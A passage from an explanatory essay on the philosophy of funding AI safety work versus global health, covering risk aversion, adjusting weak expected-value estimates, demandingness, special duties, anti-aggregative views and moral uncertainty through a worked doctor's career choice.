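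An invented example shows how this can happen. A long happy future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and a long miserable future is worth −100. The risk-averse rule starts with the value of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, it adds the gain over the outcome just below it, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. In the first row of the table, that gives −100 + 100 × 0.8² + 100 × 0.3² = −27.

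| | Happy | Extinct | Miserable | Expected value | Risk-averse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10 | −27 |
| After work against extinction | 36% | 40% | 24% | 12 | −29 |
| After work against misery | 40% | 50% | 10% | 30 | −3 |

Working to prevent extinction raises the expected value but lowers the risk-averse value, because it makes the worst outcome more likely. Under the same rule, however, preventing extinction raises both values if the chance of extinction starts at 10% and the odds of happiness versus misery stay the same.

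Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion strengthens their case because they want to prevent catastrophes. Whether this holds for AI depends on what an unfriendly superintelligence would do. If it would leave a vast and miserable population, preventing it resembles the last row, and a risk-averse altruist has even more reason to fund the work. If it would leave an empty universe, preventing it resembles the middle row, and Pettigrew's challenge applies.

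### Adjusting weak estimates

A donor can also accept expected value but distrust the estimates. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations. Holden Karnofsky gave donors similar advice in a 2011 GiveWell post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that they should combine each estimate with a prior, which is what they would have expected before seeing it. The weaker the evidence behind an estimate, the closer the final answer should stay to the prior.

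If both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

prior + [*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)] × (estimate − prior),

where *s* is how much projects typically vary and *e* is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose most projects save about five lives per $100,000, and *s* is also five. The errors in this comparison are invented:

| | Bednets | Speculative project |
|---|---|---|
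| Estimated lives saved per $100,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Typical error | 2 | 500 |
| Weight on the estimate | 86% | 0.01% |
| Adjusted estimate | 22 | 5.1 |

The speculative project looked 40 times better, but after the adjustment bednets are about four times better.

The adjustment works against a mugger only if the error grows with the claim. If the typical error stayed at 500, an estimate of a trillion lives would still be adjusted to about 100 million. If the error were always half the estimate, a claim of a trillion lives would move the donor less than a claim of 1,000.

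The adjustment can also fail if projects vary by multiples, so that a few are hundreds of times better than the typical one. Suppose the typical project saves 0.001 lives per $100, and projects are commonly ten times better or worse than that. Suppose also that Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate for AI safety, 100 lives per $100, has a typical error of a factor of 1,000. After the adjustment, AI safety has an even chance of saving more than 0.003 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets save. But the small chance of a huge success again raises its average, to about 0.034 lives, compared with 0.024 for bednets if the bednet estimate is off by less than a factor of two.

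The choice of prior matters too. Eradicating smallpox saved tens of millions of lives for a few hundred million dollars, which a donor with the first prior would have thought practically impossible. Supporters of AI safety can say that preventing an AI takeover would be a rare success of the same kind, though critics can answer that people who expect such a success are usually wrong.

*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* supports the critics with a comparison to investing. Most people who act on an opinion such as "Indian shares will outperform all others" would do better to buy a bit of everything, even if they have good reasons for their opinion. The essay draws on Karnofsky's later distinction between sequence thinking, which multiplies a series of best guesses, and cluster thinking, which weighs several separate arguments without letting any one dominate. Sequence thinking that assumes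 10²⁴ future lives would justify spending the entire US GDP to lower existential risk by about one in 200 trillion. A cluster thinker would also ask whether anyone could tell if the money had worked, and whether the people spending it had ever achieved anything similar.

### Numbers that could justify anything

Part of Masrani's complaint about fiddling with the numbers is that putting guesses about AI into the same formula as GiveWell's measurements hides the difference between them. His best example comes from an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which estimated that $10,000 spent on preventing a repressive world government would save 100 lives on average, against about three if spent on malaria charities. The draft assumed a quadrillion future lives. If it had assumed ten trillion, the same calculation would have given one life, fewer than the malaria charities would save.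 Masrani adds that a critic could invent an even bigger class of risk and use it to divert money from existential risks.

Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection. They answer that a set of probabilities can be unreasonable even if nobody can prove it wrong, and that only unreasonable ones make bednets the better choice. This is a good answer to someone who says that any number is as good as any other. It's less convincing for the main estimate, where AI safety would still beat bednets if the spending had a trillionth of the effect they assume. No study of AI could measure an effect that small, so anyone who relies on this margin is no longer relying on evidence about what safety work achieves.

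They invite readers to use their own figure for the number of future lives. With 10¹⁴ lives, the answer could change with evidence about how likely a catastrophe is or how much of the risk $1 billion would remove.

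## From the most valuable act to what a person ought to do

Suppose that AI safety work has the highest expected value. A doctor with job offers from a malaria clinic and an AI safety research group can still ask whether it would be wrong to choose the clinic.

Some invented numbers illustrate the choice. At the clinic, she would save 25 children a year for 40 years, or 1,000 in total. Her research career would be worth $10 million of safety spending. Under Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, that would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. This would save an average of 800 lives if only people alive today count, 10 million on the restricted estimate of the future population, and 10¹⁷ on the main estimate.

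A strict utilitarian thinks a person ought always to do the most valuable act. But nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor and give his organs to five dying patients, even though this would save more lives. Philosophers call a moral limit like this a side-constraint. Most people also think you may keep both your kidneys even though a stranger needs one, and philosophers call that permission a prerogative. If there are side-constraints or prerogatives, the most valuable act may not be the one a person ought to do.

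### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill argue from two premises that, when enough is at stake, a person ought to do the most valuable act, even on moral views that include constraints and prerogatives.

1. If some options are vastly better than the others, violate no serious constraint and cost the person comparatively little, the person ought to choose one that is the best or nearly the best.
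2. The most important choices people face today, including the choice of a career, are like this.

It follows that the doctor ought to choose one of the best options or something close to it. What she ought to do depends on her evidence, so if her research hastened a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, she wouldn't have acted wrongly.

The first premise denies only that minor considerations can outweigh enormous ones. It allows that a parent may always save their own child, and that nobody may ever torture, whatever the stakes. Common moral judgments support it. Critics of Kant complain that he forbade lying even to save a friend's life, and in wartime people accept that they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that their argument would excuse atrocities for the sake of the future. They say that France, for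 example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

The conclusion is still a strong one, because "nearly the best" is a strict standard. If AI safety work does 22 times as much good as work on pandemics for the same small sacrifice, a doctor who chose pandemics would fall far short of that standard, though she would still do vastly more good than at the clinic.

### Freedom to choose whom to help

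The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise. She thinks the duty to help others is limited from the start, so a person must help often enough but may decide whom to help and how. On this view, the doctor does her duty at the clinic, and the number of future lives doesn't change that.

Richard Chappell defends the premise in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. He imagines a person whose finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. Refusing to press it because one's chosen cause is music would be indecent. If the person could instead press a second button that supports the arts, some people might allow that choice, but not if the first button would prevent a genocide.

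Comparing a career change to pressing a button is fairer than it looks if the doctor would be about equally happy in either job. A career change requires far more sacrifice, but she has to give up something whichever job she takes.

Chappell also argues that a good person wants to know more than what duty requires. Even if the doctor is free to choose the clinic, she can ask which choice she has the strongest reasons to make, and he thinks the stakes clearly matter to that question. Unruh could accept much of this, since it makes the research job the wiser choice without making it wrong to choose the clinic.

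### How much morality can demand

Greaves and MacAskill's second premise is that the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They find this clearest when someone has already decided how much to give and is choosing where to give it, or is choosing a career. They are less sure how much income a person or a society should give up. They say only that, if there is a limit on required sacrifice, hardly anyone in a rich country is near it.

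A natural way to set such a limit is to let people give their own welfare extra weight. If the doctor may count her own interests *k* times as heavily as a stranger's, she has to make a sacrifice only when the good it does others is more than *k* times her own loss. Mogensen shows in *Moral demands and the far future* that this works badly when the future is large. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. A person may refuse to die to achieve that reduction only if *k* is above 100 million.

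The doctor's sacrifice is smaller, but she has the same problem. Suppose leaving medicine would be as bad for her as losing a tenth of her life. On the restricted estimate, she may refuse to leave only if *k* is at least about 100 million. But someone with that prerogative could also refuse to take a one-in-100-million risk of death, even if taking it were certain to save a child. Driving five miles carries about that risk, so she could let the child die to avoid a ten-mile drive.

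Another proposal is that nobody has to do more than their fair share, meaning what they would have to do if everyone did their part. This sharply limits what the doctor owes the world's poor, since modest gifts from all rich people would help a great deal. Mogensen argues that it doesn't similarly limit what we owe future people, because our own sacrifices do more good the more we can rely on later generations to do their part.

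He illustrates this with a standard economic model of saving. If everyone in every generation complies, the share of output that each generation should save is

(*r* − δ) / (η × *r*),

where *r* is the return on capital, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *r* at 4%, δ at 0.1% and η at 1, the share is 97.5%. Doubling η halves it, but also makes the duty to the living poor harsher. A person who consumes $36,000 a year would then have to give up as much as half of it to spare someone on $360 a 1% loss.

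AI safety is a less extreme case than saving, since a research field can use only a limited number of people. If everyone did their part, most doctors might owe the field no more than a small tax. The fair-share view could then excuse this doctor from research if she paid her share.

When the subject is poverty, utilitarians have a good reply to the complaint that their theory demands too much. A morality that lets the rich keep their luxuries is also demanding, because it requires the poor to endure hunger and disease. Mogensen points out that this reply stops working once the money goes to the far future. Utilitarianism then requires the poor to go without help that other theories would at least permit. In the doctor's case, the children who would have lived if she had gone to the clinic bear the greatest sacrifice.

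Being required to make a sacrifice is also different from being required to use it well. Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) describes a collapsing building with two children inside. You can save one or both, and either way you will lose your arms. Most people think you may stay outside, but that it would be wrong to go in and save only one. Similarly, the doctor may be free to take a comfortable job in private practice, yet have no good excuse for choosing the less useful of two equally hard jobs. This is the best answer to the demandingness objection, although it assumes that the children at the clinic have no special claim on her.

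### Special duties

They might have one. Suppose she grew up in Uganda, taxpayers there paid for her training, and the clinic is in her home district. Many people would say she owes her compatriots something she doesn't owe strangers a million years from now. Thomas Pogge has argued that rich countries help keep poor ones poor through the rules of trade and finance. If he is right, a doctor from a rich country may owe the living poor compensation, and she can't repay that debt by giving the money to somebody else, however much more good it would do.

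Closeness in time may matter too. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends the unpopular view that closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save. *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (Mogensen 2022) considers whether each generation may favour itself and the next few, much as people favour their relatives. Mogensen finds several apparent limitations to this idea, but they largely disappear when the whole global community is deciding, as with climate change. So partiality may give humanity a better reason to discount the far future than it gives an individual doctor.

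If special ties simply multiply the weight of a life, the clinic comes out ahead on the restricted estimate only when each patient counts more than 10,000 times as much as a future stranger. But people don't usually think of ties this way. A father who saves his daughter instead of two strangers hasn't calculated that she counts at least twice as much as each of them, and he wouldn't change his mind if there were 20. For someone who sees her patients like that, the size of *N* doesn't matter.

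But few people feel that strongly about patients they haven't met. An unfriendly superintelligence would also threaten the doctor's family and compatriots, so partiality toward them gives her some reason to want the research done, if not to do it herself.

The non-identity problem is another difference between her patients and the people of the far future. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that this problem may prevent the step from "best" to "ought", even if the value at stake is astronomical. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would remove most of the case for fighting climate change, since nearly all the expected damage will fall on people who aren't born yet, and any serious climate policy changes who they will be. This is a strong reply to the view that we owe future people nothing, but it doesn't show that future people's claims are as strong as those of a sick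 child.

### Adding up small chances

The most direct objection to the first premise comes from philosophers who deny that many small benefits can outweigh one large one. Mogensen uses T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think we ought to rescue him no matter how many viewers are watching.

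The claim that rescuing Jones is the better outcome is hard to defend. Sparing a large enough crowd from slightly milder pain would be better than sparing Jones, sparing a still larger crowd from even milder pain would be better than that, and so on down to sparing football fans from annoyance. If "better than" is transitive, sparing enough fans from annoyance is better than sparing Jones.

The same steps don't prove that we ought to leave him there, because "ought to do this rather than that" may not be transitive. Suppose a runaway train is about to kill five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, killing her, rather than let the five die. You ought to let the five die rather than push her in front of the train, which would stop it but leave her with a life barely worth living. But it isn't true that you ought to divert the train rather than push her, since the five survive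 either way and she is better off injured than dead. So it can be true that we ought to rescue Jones however great the value on the fans' side, which means that high stakes alone don't determine what we ought to do.

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. On average it would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment, but it would give each person in the country only a tiny chance of being saved.

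Curran argues that Arthur should still treat the ten. Each patient would go from certain death to almost certain survival, while each citizen would gain a one-in-two-million chance of being saved. Most philosophers who restrict aggregation let similar claims add up, so saving ten people from quadriplegia can take priority over saving one from death. To decide which claims are similar enough, Curran adapts a test from Alex Voorhoeve, under which your claim to avoid a loss can compete with another person's claim only if you would be allowed to refuse to bear that loss to save them. If a child is choking on the far side of a road, you have to cross it to help, despite a tiny risk that a car will kill you. Tiny risks of death therefore can't compete with near-certain death, however many people face them.

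Looking at outcomes instead of each person's prospects doesn't help Arthur. If the citizens faced separate risks, he could tell the patients that he expected to save about 50 other people. But an AI catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so he is almost certain that the research will save nobody. Curran argues against comparing the deaths first and allowing for their improbability afterwards, because we could then never open a flight path over an island with one inhabitant. No amount of saved time could outweigh the minuscule chance that a plane falls on him.

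The contrast is less extreme for the doctor. When she chooses her career, nobody knows which children will fall ill. If 100,000 children grow up in the district during her 40 years there, each has a 1% chance of being one of those she saves. Her research would improve each person's chances by only 1 in 10 million, so the benefit to each child from her clinic work is still 100,000 times greater.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also improve any other person's prospects only by a tiny amount, and so can a voter or a protester, but at least some of them have a duty to act. In a footnote they concede that these cases may differ from the doctor's, since none of these people gives up a chance to save many identified lives. This difference matters little while the doctor is choosing a career, but a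 great deal if she already works at the clinic and has a ward full of patients.

Curran's test also gives a different result for the field as a whole. If researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, each living person's chance of survival rises by one percentage point. Many of us would say that you may refuse to run a 1% risk of death to save a stranger. Claims of that size might therefore compete with the patients' claims and add up, so a government could have good reason to fund research that each researcher, considered alone, ought to turn down. Curran accepts that restrictions on aggregation have awkward results. They seem to rule out much present-day work against natural disasters, for instance. Perhaps no consistent theory can fit all our judgements about these cases.

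Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, explains why the high-stakes premise looked so plausible. In the usual examples, such as lying to save ten lives, each person who benefits has a stronger claim than the person who loses. By contrast, leaving someone to die so that nobody in the history of the universe ever broke a fingernail might produce an enormous total benefit, but few people would think it right.

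Heikkinen's example is a donor choosing between cash for about a thousand poor households and a gift to MIRI, and the most plausible theories of this kind are said to favour the households. But a footnote adds the condition that the expected value of the gift to MIRI must not be overwhelmingly larger. Without this condition, the theory would sacrifice any number of unidentified people to save one identified person. On the main estimate, research does 100 trillion times as much good as the clinic, which is overwhelmingly more. A moderate version of the view therefore supports the doctor's choice only if something else has already lowered that ratio.

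### Acting without knowing which view is right

The doctor may find several of these views plausible. If she maximises expected value across moral theories, she multiplies the value each theory gives an act by her credence in that theory. Suppose she divides her credence between the total view and a theory that gives the research no weight. Both theories count the 1,000 children. The table shows the average value of the research, in lives.

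| Credence in the total view | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹⁶ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10¹³ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

On the main estimate, she should choose research even if she is 99.9999999% sure that the total view is false. Her considered opinion hardly affects the choice, because the result depends almost entirely on the theory that assigns the largest values. This resembles the problem of fanaticism about outcomes, but here the tiny probability is that a moral theory is true.

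The calculation assumes that a life has the same value on both theories, but nobody has shown how to compare value across theories. If we rescaled the theories so that the gap in value between the two jobs was equally large on each, she would follow the theory she thought more likely. Other theories could also dominate the calculation in the same way. If she gave a small credence to an absolute duty never to abandon a patient, and treated a breach of it as infinitely bad, that duty would outweigh all 10²⁴ lives.

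She could also just act on her favourite theory. That avoids comparing theories, but it gives no weight to a view she thinks 49% likely, even when an enormous amount is at stake according to that view and very little according to her favourite.

In 2009 Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, suggested a compromise in which each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its credibility. The delegates debate, make deals and vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates act as if an option with 30% of the votes had a 30% chance of winning, which gives minorities something to bargain with.

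Suppose the doctor gives 70 seats to theories that put living patients first and 30 to the total view. The majority could send her to the clinic and offer the minority a tenth of her salary. If she earns $50,000 a year, she would give $200,000 over her career, a fiftieth of what her research would have been worth. On the restricted estimate, that donation would still save 200,000 lives on average, 200 times as many as her work at the clinic. With one seat in a billion, the total view would have had almost no bargaining power.

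The idea's weakness is that nobody has settled how the delegates would bargain. A parliament that decides only on her job may reach a different result from one that plans her whole life. Delegates who care about a single issue can also trade away everything else to win on it, so the total view could have more influence than its seats suggest.

A simpler approach for large funders is to give each outlook its own budget, as Coefficient Giving does, so that no outlook can absorb the others' money just because it implies higher stakes. The forum post *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism* similarly recommends a minimum level of effort for duties to people alive now and limited spending on remote catastrophes.

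A convinced supporter of the total view can't justify dividing the money by appealing to diminishing returns, though the argument is common. On the restricted estimate, the value of another dollar for AI safety would have to fall 4,000-fold before any money should go to bednets. The justification for dividing the money is a refusal to base the whole decision on one theory's estimates. If that theory is true, the divided money does less good than it could have.

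A career is harder to divide between causes than a budget, but a profession can divide its members between them. If 100 doctors shared this doctor's doubts, ten could move to AI safety while 90 stayed in medicine. The choice of who moves should depend partly on who would be good at AI safety work.

### Personal fit

Career advisers use "personal fit" to mean how well someone would do in a particular job compared with other people who might do it. It matters most when the causes do similar amounts of good. If only people alive today count, the doctor would save 1,000 lives at the clinic and 800 through research if she were as good as the researcher in the example, so she would have to be more than 25% better than the researcher for switching to make sense. If the risk from AI is 5% instead of 0.1%, the 800 becomes 40,000, and research is the better choice unless she would be less than a fortieth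 as good as the researcher.

On the astronomical estimates, personal fit hardly affects the choice between research and medicine. Even with 10¹⁴ future lives, she could be a thousandth as productive as that researcher and still do ten times as much good as in medicine. This assumes that a poor researcher achieves little rather than doing harm, but safety work can backfire.

Fit does affect how she should help, because one person's impact can be far from the average. Suppose one researcher in ten does as much good as $91 million of spending and the other nine do as much as $1 million each. The average is $10 million, but the typical researcher does only a tenth as much good as that. If the doctor has good evidence that she wouldn't be exceptional, she could do more good by working at a hospital in a rich country and giving $50,000 a year to AI safety, a total of $2 million over 40 years.

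Pandemic work might still suit her better. If a dollar spent on AI does 22 times as much good as one spent on pandemics, but her medical training makes her work worth $30 million in pandemics and only $1 million in AI, she should choose pandemic work.

She probably doesn't know yet which kind of researcher she would be. Before turning down the clinic for good, she could take a six-month research fellowship and ask experienced people to judge her work. If no one replaced her at the clinic during those six months, about 12 children would die whom she would have saved.
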